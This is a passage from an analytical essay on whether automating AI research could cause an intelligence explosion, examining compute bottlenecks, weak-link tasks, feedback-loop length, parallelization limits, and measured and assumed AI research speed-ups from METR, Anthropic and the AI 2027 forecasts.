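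None of the three experiments varies the number of researchers, so they would not measure λ directly. AI agents make it much easier to run an experiment that does. An experimenter could set 10, 100 and 1,000 copies of the same agent to work on the same problem, with the same total compute for experiments, and compare how fast they improve the software. Letting each group continue for longer would show how quickly further improvements become harder to find, which β describes. The results would apply only to that problem and that agent, but they would come from the kind of labour that an explosion depends on, and they would separate λ from β, which historical data cannot do.

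AI companies could also improve the estimates without running experiments, by reporting how they divide their research spending among staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring such reports. With yearly figures, researchers would no longer have to estimate compute's share from a single OpenAI budget, as Ho and Whitfill did, and could fit the law of motion to research effort that companies had measured.

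## Limits from compute, unautomated tasks and waiting time

An r above 1 leads to an explosion only if each addition to the AI workforce remains useful. AI researchers need compute for experiments, may depend on people for some tasks, and have to wait for training runs to finish. Each of these limits has its own parameter, and there is less evidence on each of them than on r.

### A hundred times the labour with the same compute

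The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), describes how easily one input replaces another. Economists often combine research compute K and labour L, both measured relative to today's level, into research effort like this:

E = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ (gamma) is compute's current share of research spending. If σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ). The table shows how much effort rises when AI multiplies labour by 100 and compute stays the same.

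| σ | Compute is half of spending | Compute is two-thirds of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98× | 1.49× |
| 1 | 10× | 4.6× |
| 2 | 30× | 16× |

With a σ of 0.5 and equal shares, the brackets contain 0.5 + 0.5/100, or 0.505, so effort is 1/0.505, or about 1.98. Even unlimited labour would only double effort. Economists call inputs complements if σ is below 1, because a shortage of one limits what the other can do, and substitutes if σ is above 1.

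*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the conditions under which software progress would explode with compute fixed. If σ is above 1, r has to exceed 1, the familiar condition. If σ equals 1, r has to exceed 1/(1−γ), where γ is compute's share of spending. This threshold is 2 when compute is half of spending and 3 when it is two-thirds, and most central estimates of r for software would not meet it. If σ is below 1, progress explodes only if earlier discoveries make later ones easier (a negative β). A constant human staff could then cause an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

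These conditions describe what happens eventually, so they make the threshold at 1 look more important than it is in practice. With a σ of 0.9 and equal shares, a hundredfold rise in labour still raises effort 7.5 times. More labour can raise effort by at most a factor of 512, so software could improve a great deal before a lack of compute stopped it.

### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. A company that minimises costs buys more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute. Their estimate of σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises for each 1% rise in relative wages.

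This baseline method gave a σ of 2.58, which would mean that labour replaces compute easily. The standard error was 0.34, but a Monte Carlo calculation put it at 0.66, which implies a 95% interval of roughly 1.3 to 3.9.

Their second method assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the best current models, so each experiment takes more compute as those models grow. The input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is proportional to its research compute divided by its training compute. This method gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 by Monte Carlo. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

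The methods disagree because a unit of compute became cheaper relative to staff, while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to staff because training runs grew so quickly. Over the same period, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. Spending a larger share on an input as its relative price falls suggests that the inputs are substitutes, whereas spending a larger share as its relative price rises suggests that they are complements.

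Whitfill and Wu also varied the sample and the method (standard errors in brackets):

| Version | σ for raw compute | σ for frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
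| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar throughout, which is true of the right-hand column. But changing the compute price calculation moved the baseline estimate below 1, and the estimate for 2020 onwards is too imprecise to exclude 1.

Whitfill and Wu's weakest data are on research compute, which they could not observe. They took a news report that OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the second estimate could therefore be badly wrong. Applying the ratio also puts the same training-compute figures on both sides of the second regression. Any errors in those figures make the two sides match too well, which pushes the estimate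 towards complements.

Whitfill and Wu see the effect of controlling for training compute as an argument against the baseline. If raw compute were the right input, the estimate should not change, but it fell from 2.58 to about zero. The repeated figures also weaken this test, so I would not reject either method on this evidence.

To decide between them, researchers need data on each company's yearly research compute, separate from its final training runs, and on the size of its research staff, excluding sales and operations. Ho and Whitfill's proposed comparison of small and large training runs would also help. If AI gets better at predicting frontier results from small experiments, the same compute allows more useful experiments, but the second method holds this skill fixed.

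Experiments would help because compute per employee rose over the decade covered by the historical data, while an explosion would make compute per AI researcher fall, perhaps a hundredfold. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure σ directly. Trials that cut researchers' compute sharply would be the most informative.

### The weakest link

A shortage of human work can limit research, just as a shortage of compute can. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model the economy as a set of essential tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. They call the tasks "weak links" because the scarcest one limits output.

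Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of costs, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of US output, so infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%. Infinite productivity in cognitive work that makes up a third of the economy would raise output by less than 20%. If the elasticity of substitution were 0.75, the gain from cognitive work would be 238%.

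In this calculation, the replaced workers stay idle. If they move to the remaining tasks and are equally good at them, the exponent becomes 1/(1−σ), which makes the gains much larger. The table shows both versions for a research team whose only cost is labour, using an elasticity of 0.3.

| Share of research tasks that AI does | People stay on their old tasks | People move to the remaining tasks |
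|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3× | 2.7× |
| 90% | 2.7× | 27× |
| 99% | 7.2× | 720× |

Weak links therefore slow research much less if human researchers can concentrate on the tasks AI cannot do. Real researchers would fall between the two columns, since an engineer who no longer writes code may not be good at choosing experiments.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the economy, with automation speeding up the discovery of new ideas. In one version, machines improve as fast as they have across American business, and growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In the other, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If such tasks remain, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at them, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

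They mark these numbers as preliminary. In a July blog post, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor quotes 13% growth by 2040 for the fastest scenario and objects that automation will come early enough to raise growth to at least 30%. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to this disagreement about weak links.

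### Whether automation can outrun the weak links

In a simple simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, growth accelerates much faster, becoming infinite within six years with full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere. If AI automates the same share of tasks in every sector, 13% is enough for growth to eventually become explosive, and 8% is enough to double the long-run growth rate.

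These figures assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, so human work never becomes a hard limit. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by the paper's four economists, acknowledges this assumption and calls bottlenecks an important feature of the economics of AI. It replies to Jones and Tonetti that explosive growth remains possible if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

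In Jones and Tonetti's equations, if AI takes over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year and people move to the rest, output grows by about x/(1−σ) a year. Their two simulations start with x at 1.7% and 4%, which adds 2.4 and 5.7 percentage points to annual growth. If AI instead took over half of the remaining tasks every year, output would grow 2.7-fold a year, even with an elasticity σ of 0.3. This growth would last only as long as the halving continued, and the halving would eventually stop if some tasks always needed people.

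The two groups therefore agree on more than their headline numbers suggest. Both find that growth can explode if the human share of tasks keeps shrinking quickly, and both find that a permanent human bottleneck would prevent it. They differ mainly on the speed of automation and on the elasticity, and they take most of their numbers from outside AI research:

| Parameter | Jones and Tonetti | Davidson and colleagues |
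|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between tasks | 0.3, based on studies of capital and labour | 1, a common simplification |
| Returns to research | Bloom and colleagues' estimates for the US economy | Bloom and colleagues, and Ho and colleagues' study of language models |
| Automation | History of US business and the computer industry | Chosen for each scenario, combined with labour's share of US income |

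The elasticity of 0.3 has some support in the wider economy. A review of many studies found an average elasticity between capital and labour of 0.3, though newer estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than these estimates, which also reflect companies' freedom to automate more tasks. They also point out that computers' share of business income fell from about 4.3% to 3.0% after 2000, although computing power grew enormously. Such a fall is expected if the elasticity is below 1, but it doesn't show how the tasks within AI research depend on each other.

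Jones and Tonetti's automation rates are less well supported. They asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when companies had automated them, a method they call "heroic". The estimates imply that machines in American business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If ChatGPT's automation rate is twice the true one, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

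An estimate for AI research would need different data. Benjamin Jones (2025) models AI's effect on a research field using the share of tasks that AI performs, its productivity at them and the strength of bottlenecks. Researchers could measure all three for AI development. AI development has no physical work like nursing or rewiring a building to slow automation, so the remaining human tasks might disappear sooner than in the economy as a whole.

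### The length of the feedback loop

Researchers need time to find a software improvement, build it into a new AI system and put that system to work. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord calls the length of this loop the generation time. He proves that capability can pass every finite level before a fixed date, known as a vertical asymptote, only if the generation time approaches zero.

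Each loop adds a finite amount of capability, so reaching an asymptote requires infinitely many loops in a finite period. This is impossible if the time per loop never falls below some minimum, however large the gains are. The loops must also shrink fast enough. Loops of 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on fit into two years, but loops of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on take infinitely long in total. The gains must also add up without limit, though they don't have to grow from one loop to the next.

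A minimum generation time can still allow very fast progress. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who double computing speed in two years, then work twice as fast and double it again in one year, and so on, until computing speed becomes infinite after four years. If each generation must take at least a month, computing speed is instead 64 times its starting level after four years, and then doubles every month, or grows about 4,000-fold a year.

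Longer loops can delay an explosion even before its final stage. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, which assumes the AI workforce is updated continuously, software improves about 370-fold in 17 months, by which time its growth rate has risen tenfold. If better AI researchers arrive only once every three months, when a new model finishes training, the same improvement takes about 27 months.

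AI research has many improvement loops, and Ord's examples range from seconds for redesigning the software around a model to months for improving pretraining and decades for replacing today's chip-making technology. He expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements if nothing else changes. A company could update its AI workforce more often than every three months by adjusting existing models, but the larger gains might still have to wait for a new training run.

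Ord thinks growth in an explosion would probably accelerate while AI shortens the loop, settle into a much faster exponential when the loop cannot get any shorter, and slow as software approaches its limits. Equations with an asymptote can only hold for a limited time anyway, so his result mainly affects where they stop working. Fast progress could still be unsafe without an asymptote, since a steady tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of AI progress into each year.

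Growth measurements alone are not enough to detect this limit. Software that improved by 10%, 20% and 30% in successive months would be accelerating, but it would never reach an asymptote if that pattern continued. Ord suggests that governments consider requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

### Limits on working in parallel

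A large enough workforce can also run out of useful work to do in parallel. The usual equation doesn't include this limit, even with λ below 1. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to design, build and test improvements in sequence.

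The article summarises his paper *The bounded parallelizability of R&D*, which adds a ceiling to the equation. Effective research effort is either the research inputs available or the most that can be used with current tools for dividing and coordinating work, whichever is smaller. If λ is 0.5, a millionfold increase in researchers would make progress 1,000 times as fast without the ceiling. If current tools allow only a ten-thousandfold increase to be used, progress is 100 times as fast, and researchers beyond that number add nothing.

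What happens next depends on how quickly the ceiling rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as research inputs, the usual result holds.
- If it rises more slowly than inputs but faster than technology as a whole, progress still explodes, but later.
- If it rises only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation makes progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

In Trammell's model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. Past data provide little evidence about the ceiling if, as he thinks, a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. A rapid increase in AI researchers could make the ceiling matter for the first time.

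AI may start with a much higher ceiling than people. Copies of a model have the same knowledge, can exchange code and experiment logs directly, and don't need years of training. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time gain, after which further gains would again depend on research. But copies also have the same biases, so they may try similar ideas.

Giving the same problem to differently sized groups of agents, as in the experiment that could separate λ from β, would also show how many agents can work on it before most additional ones duplicate work. Trammell suggests testing how that number changes with better coordination tools, which would show how fast the ceiling rises. That rate matters more for an explosion than the ceiling's current height.

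### Values set by leaving a parameter out

Many takeoff models leave out some or all of these parameters. Modellers have few data for estimating them, and the equation is much easier to solve without them. But omitting a parameter has the same effect as giving it a fixed value:

| What the model leaves out | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Compute as a separate research input | Labour can make up for any shortage of compute |
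| Human tasks after full automation | People do no essential research work |
| Generation time | Each improvement speeds up research instantly |
| A ceiling on parallel work | Any number of researchers can work at once |

All of these values favour a faster explosion, and a Monte Carlo simulation that never varies them leaves out the uncertainty about them.

Modellers can instead leave out labour, as Whitfill, Snodin and Becker did in their main forecast. The choice to include labour, compute or both can therefore determine a model's result before anyone estimates r.

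Models that count only the number of AI researchers leave out gains in their quality. Better researchers could choose better experiments and so need less compute, and they could invent better ways to divide up work. Including the limits from compute, unautomated tasks and waiting time without these gains would bias a forecast towards slow takeoff.

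## How much AI speeds up AI research, measured and assumed

Takeoff models also need a speed-up, the factor by which AI assistance multiplies the pace of research. Researchers have tried to measure it for today's AI, mostly by asking people who use AI at work, but forecasters have had to assume it for AI that does all the coding or all the research. These numbers are hard to compare because "speed-up" can refer to writing code, finishing a task, a researcher's total output or AI progress as a whole.

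### From lines of code to AI progress

AI can write 80% of a company's code and still make AI progress only about 9% faster. Suppose researchers spend no time on the code that AI writes and write the other 20% as fast as before. Coding is then five times as fast. If coding used to take half their working time, the same work now takes 0.5 + 0.5/5, or 60%, of the time, so each researcher gets 1.67 times as much done. Even instant coding would only double their output, because the other half of their work would take as long as before. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

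Researchers also need compute for experiments. If compute takes two-thirds of research spending and the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1, multiplying labour by 1.67 multiplies research effort by 1.67^(1/3), or 1.19. Suppose software then improves 1.19 times as fast. If half of AI progress comes from software and half from larger training runs, which continue to grow at their old pace, overall AI progress speeds up by a factor of 1.09.

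| Quantity | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | 80% |
| Speed of coding | 5× |
| Output per researcher | 1.67× |
| Pace of software progress | 1.19× |
| Pace of AI progress | 1.09× |

The true effect could be smaller because researchers have to check AI's code. If checking takes half as long as writing the code would have, output per researcher rises by only 25%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at the company. The effect could be larger if AI also helps to plan experiments or interpret results, which would shorten the half of the job that the example leaves unchanged.

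### Trials, transcripts and surveys

In early 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The slowdown is weak evidence about the coding agents of 2026, but the developers' mistaken belief is a reason to distrust self-reported speedups.

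Trials like this are becoming more expensive, because skilled people now lose more by working without AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) describes a cheaper method. An AI judge read 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions by seven METR staff and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times the time the staff actually spent. METR treats these results as an upper bound on productivity gains, because people tend to use AI on the tasks it does best and might not have done some of those tasks at all without it.

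METR (2026) surveyed technical workers on how much AI had changed the value of their work. Respondents estimated a gain of 1.3× for March 2025 and 2× for March 2026, and forecast 2.5× for March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the trial. An early look at respondents' public work also suggested that the highest estimates were too high.

Anthropic has reported larger gains. In March 2026 it polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower, partly because of METR's findings. Sixteen employees answered an earlier survey about Claude Opus 4.6, with estimates ranging from 1.3× to 8× and a median of 2×.

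Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that the claim is strong if taken literally, because it means Anthropic would do equally well if its technical staff had no AI but did four hours of work in every hour. Its full title adds that such a gain would "radically shorten my timelines".

| Measurement | Quantity | Result | Source of the figure |
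|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | Speed on tasks | 0.84× | Randomised trial |
| METR, January 2026 | Speed on AI-assisted tasks | 1.5–13× | AI judge |
| METR, March 2026 | Value of a worker's output | 2× | Workers' own estimates |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Output per researcher | 4× | Employees' own estimates |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | Code merged per engineer per day | 8× the 2024 level | Company records |
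| Anthropic, May 2026 | Share of merged code written by AI | over 80% | Company records |

None of these figures measures the pace of AI progress. OpenAI's self-reported completion rates for its own research tasks don't measure it either, because they show which tasks AI can finish but not how much sooner the company makes discoveries. In July 2026 OpenAI also reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This is good evidence that the company finds such AI useful, but compute use is an input to research and doesn't measure how fast the research advances.

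### Whether eight times the code means twice the research

Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, uses the eightfold rise in code to argue that coding agents alone have probably more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers.

In the Amdahl example, researchers do the same mix of work as before, so code output rises by the same factor as their other work, 1.67. By Kwa's reasoning, if coding was half the job and every project needed a fixed ratio of code to other work, code output could at most double. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that researchers have found uses for much more code per project.

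How much this adds to output depends on how well code substitutes for other work. With an elasticity of substitution of 1, researchers spend the same share of their time coding as before. If coding takes half their time, eight times as much code raises output by a factor of 8^(1/2), or about 2.8. If it takes a third, the factor is 8^(1/3), or 2.

Kwa assumes that a line of code is as useful and concise as before 2025, and he notes that others at METR disagree. Redwood Research doubts that new code is as valuable. It guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to generate code of very low value. A reader objected that developers at good companies remain responsible for the quality of what they merge, so the value of merged code should not fall that far.

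Anthropic gives an example that fits both views. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic lists them as work that would not otherwise have happened, so counting them as four years of saved labour would overstate the gain.

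### What agents add to a well-optimised program

Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a small program that trains an AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3× in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4×. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original program leaves, and that real training runs would not speed up by the same factor.

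METR has tested agents on a program with much less room for improvement. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of error as quickly as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR's *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (2026) recommends contests of this kind because their long human record lets researchers compare agents with people.

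METR (2026) first estimated the cost of human-made improvements. In interviews, two leading contributors recalled spending about 14 hours on each 1% improvement. An AI judge estimated the effort behind all the records, and after METR scaled those estimates up to match the interviews, they came to about 16 hours per 1% improvement. At $150 an hour, a 1% improvement costs roughly $2,500.

METR then let six AI models work alone on improving the March 2026 record, spending up to $10,000 per run on the AI and on chips for experiments. For each model, it calculated an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Agents give better value than people only below that budget.

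GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no progress that held up when retested. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, which gave them expenditure horizons of $2,300 and $3,300. By comparison, METR values all the human work on the NanoGPT speedrun at about $250,000. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about half of GPT-5.5's gain and 60% of Opus 4.8's, but called most of the agents' work "fiddling with knobs". METR concludes that agents working alone have had little effect on progress in NanoGPT.

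The dollar figures are rough. The expenditure horizon of Opus 4.8 would be $120 if people could make a 1% improvement for $1,000, and $14,400 if it cost them $10,000. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the agents, because chips accounted for 70–90% of their costs, while METR counted only labour costs for people. But METR doubts that cheaper experiments would have raised the agents' best results much.

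I find the small size of the improvements more informative than the dollar figures. A speed-up of 52× on one program and 1.5% on another can both be accurate, because agents quickly find certain kinds of improvement and then run out of them. METR compares this to picking the apples within reach, after which sending a second agent to the same tree adds little. Leading AI companies have probably already made many of the easy improvements to their training code, so the speedrun seems the better guide to what an agent could add there.

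METR tested only agents working alone, so people assisted by AI might have done much better. METR also did not test the newer models Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

The human record is also relevant to β, the parameter for how quickly ideas get harder to find. The labour needed for a 1% improvement stayed about the same while training speed doubled, which suggests a β near zero and therefore a much higher r than most published estimates. METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range, and its estimates of effort are too uncertain to overturn the other estimates of r.

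### How strong the feedback loop is now

AI can help researchers a great deal without making progress accelerate. Progress accelerates only if each improvement in AI raises research effort by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next one. Cunningham and colleagues model this as a network of quantities joined by elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities around it, so a single low elasticity weakens the whole loop.

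With the stock of compute fixed, their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is:

r × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to software efficiency) > 1

They set r at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Past models gained about 6.5 points each time training compute grew by a factor of e (2.72), and they assume better software has the same effect. The remaining link therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point of capability must raise research effort by more than about 15%.

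The paper estimates the actual figure from Anthropic's models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI now makes engineers four times as productive, as Anthropic's employees estimated, the gain is ln(4)/16, or about 9% per point. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, research effort would have had to rise almost twelvefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

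This conclusion is sensitive to each of the inputs:

- The 4× figure is a self-report, and it covers only labour. If labour has a weight of one-third, as in the Amdahl example, fourfold labour raises research effort by a factor of 1.6, or only 3% per point.
- If r is above about 1.8, a gain of 9% per point is enough. Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of r for language models was 1.89.
- The 9% is an average over 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight, the figure for those points would be 17%, which is above the threshold.

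In a METR note about the paper, Cunningham and colleagues call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

The paper also suggests using research budgets to estimate how much research effort rises with each point of capability. Based on a 2023 study, it estimates that one point of capability is worth as much as running 15–30% more copies of the AI. Multiplying this percentage by the share of research spending that goes on running AI gives the rise in research effort. At 30%, the loop would reach the threshold if running AI took about half of all research spending. At 15%, it would fall slightly short even if running AI took the whole budget. The share is unknown, though OpenAI's 100-fold increase shows that it can change quickly.

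The loop can be weak today even if r is above 1. The threshold of 1 for r assumes full automation, where research effort grows in proportion to software efficiency, so the last two links multiply to 1 and the loop's strength equals r. In the calibration, those links multiply to only about 0.56, so doubling software efficiency raises research effort by a factor of 1.5. With an r of 1.2, the loop's strength would be 0.68 today and 1.2 after full automation. Acceleration could therefore become self-sustaining later without any change in r.

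A loop that passes the threshold may also weaken later. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. However good AI becomes at improving it, total efficiency can't more than double. Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of imbalance to produce "growth spurts". AI could also become much better at optimising algorithms without improving as fast at most other work, so faster AI research would not necessarily mean faster economic growth.

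The paper lists data that AI companies could publish to improve the calibration:

- the training compute of models released since 2024, which would show how fast software efficiency is growing
- research spending on staff, data, experiments and running AI
- the share of technical advances that AI produced.

The paper suggests a cheaper substitute for randomised trials of labour and compute, in which companies ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

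### The speed-ups in AI 2027's takeoff forecast

Forecasters cannot run trials of AI more capable than today's or survey its users. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assigned a "progress multiplier" to each of four milestones in the AI 2027 scenario. A multiplier of 5 means that, with compute held constant, one week of software research with AI achieves as much as five weeks without it. They also estimated how long people without AI would need to get from each milestone to the next.

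| Milestone | Multiplier | Median time to the next milestone without AI | Basis for the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap | Guesses about separate effects |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | Small surveys and guesses |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | Extrapolation from differences between human researchers |
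| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | Comparison with the previous step |

The median times without AI add up to 118 years, and the multipliers reduce them to about one year. This result depends heavily on the size of the multipliers. The last step, which is 95 years of research without AI, takes less than five months at a constant multiplier of 250 but almost four years at 25.

Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that the superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast, leaving other work and compute as the bottlenecks. They guessed how much a company would gain by concentrating its compute on the most urgent project (1.5–3×), running smaller experiments (1.2–2×), wasting fewer of them (1.2–2×) and designing more elaborate ones (1.1–1.5×). They subtracted up to 20% because copies of one AI share blind spots. Multiplying these effects gave an overall speedup of 5.8, and they settled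 on 5.

The same method gave a multiplier of 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected as too high. They used two other methods instead. In one, they imagined all the company's researchers working 30 times as fast, with a thirtieth of the compute for each hour's worth of work. In a poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that a tenfold cut in compute would reduce the pace of research to 60%. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for frontier research, which gave a multiplier of about 7. The poll's figure would have given about 14. Adjusting for more researchers, better researchers and less diversity raised the multiplier from 7 to 26.

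The other method started from interviews with five current or former employees of AI companies. They had estimated how much overall AI progress would speed up if every employee had 30 AI copies, each working at 30 times human speed. Their answers ranged from 1.5× to 20×, with an average of about 5×. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this to convert overall AI progress into software progress, then multiplied it by 2.5 because the AIs would all be as good as the best researcher, which gave a speedup of 24×.

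The forecasters were surprised that the two methods agreed so closely, but both methods use the same factor of 2.5. That factor came from asking eight friends at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the best employee. The median answer was 6.25×, and the forecasters assumed that a real company would gain the square root of that.

The five employees' answers also give reason to doubt Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier of 5 for a superhuman coder. When the employees estimated each effect separately, the product of their estimates averaged 14×, almost three times their direct estimate of the total. People seem to overestimate a total when they build it from many plausible gains, possibly because the gains overlap. If Kokotajlo and Lifland's list of gains inflated their multiplier by the same factor, the corrected multiplier would be about 2.

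The multipliers of 250 and 2,000 have the weakest support, because they extrapolate beyond the best human researchers. The eight friends attributed a 3.25-fold difference between the best and the median employees to the choice of experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought AI could eventually improve that choice by a factor of at least 1,000, because they saw no sharply diminishing returns among the best people. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* describes how AI might achieve a similar speed-up of 2,500×, by choosing experiments 10 times as well, learning 5 times as much from each, avoiding bugs that would have wasted half of them, and using 1/25 as much compute per experiment. According to the article, any one of these would be a remarkable achievement.

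In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. They believe this is unavoidable, because there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

### The horizon an automated coder needs

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the fixed multipliers with a simulation in which the speed-up depends on coding, research taste and compute. The simulation has three stages: the first ends with an automated coder, the second with an AI that can do all AI research, and the third with superintelligence or a slowdown.

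An automated coder on its own would be as productive as a company's human coders without AI. To estimate when it will arrive, the model extends the trend in METR's time horizons until the horizon reaches a chosen length. The AI Futures Project describes this length as a guess, and Kokotajlo wonders whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether the horizon would need to be 100 years.

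Those two thresholds are about ten doublings apart. If each doubling takes 131 days, the longer threshold comes 3.7 years after the shorter one. If the first doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 8% less time than the one before, the gap is 2.6 years.

Nobody has observed an automated coder, so no data show the time horizon at which AI would reach that milestone. At most, current AI shows that some short horizons are not enough. METR put the 50% horizon of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but Anthropic still needs engineers to direct its work and review its code. Kokotajlo would rather extrapolate measured coding speed-ups, but the results so far are too inconsistent to show a trend.

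### Research taste

Once AI does all the coding, compute limits how many experiments a company can run. Further progress then depends more on choosing good experiments and learning from the results. The AI Futures Model represents this skill as research taste, which multiplies the value of each experiment. In the model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. As effective compute grows, AI's taste rises steadily along this scale and then beyond the human range.

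The AI Futures Project estimated how fast AI's research taste improves from how quickly AI has passed through the human range on other measures. This is a reasonable starting point, but research taste could improve faster or slower than those skills. The extrapolation is more speculative above the human range, where no human data can test it. An AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would have about 45 times the median researcher's taste, before applying the model's limit on taste.

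The model has a "taste-only singularity" if better taste alone would make progress accelerate after full automation, with no growth in compute and no further gains in coding. Suppose research taste doubles m times whenever software efficiency A doubles once. With everything else fixed, the growth rate of A is proportional to

A^(m−β)

Progress accelerates if m is larger than β, meaning that taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. The condition resembles the one for r, except that researchers get better rather than more numerous.

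With the model's median parameters, each doubling of the speed-up takes 20% longer than the last, so taste alone doesn't produce an explosion. The equation implies that m would have to be about 26% higher to reach the threshold, which is a small change for a parameter that no one has measured directly. In 38% of the simulations with Lifland's parameters, each doubling takes less time than the last. In 17%, doubling times shrink at least as sharply as in AI 2027's takeoff model, where each doubling took about 70% as long as the one before. These percentages depend on the ranges Lifland chose, many by judgement, so they express his uncertainty and not an observed frequency.

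In the full model, takeoff can still be fast without a taste-only singularity, because compute also grows and coding improves. The model gives a 26% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence within one year and a 43% chance within three. Lifland's own estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out automation of chip design and production.

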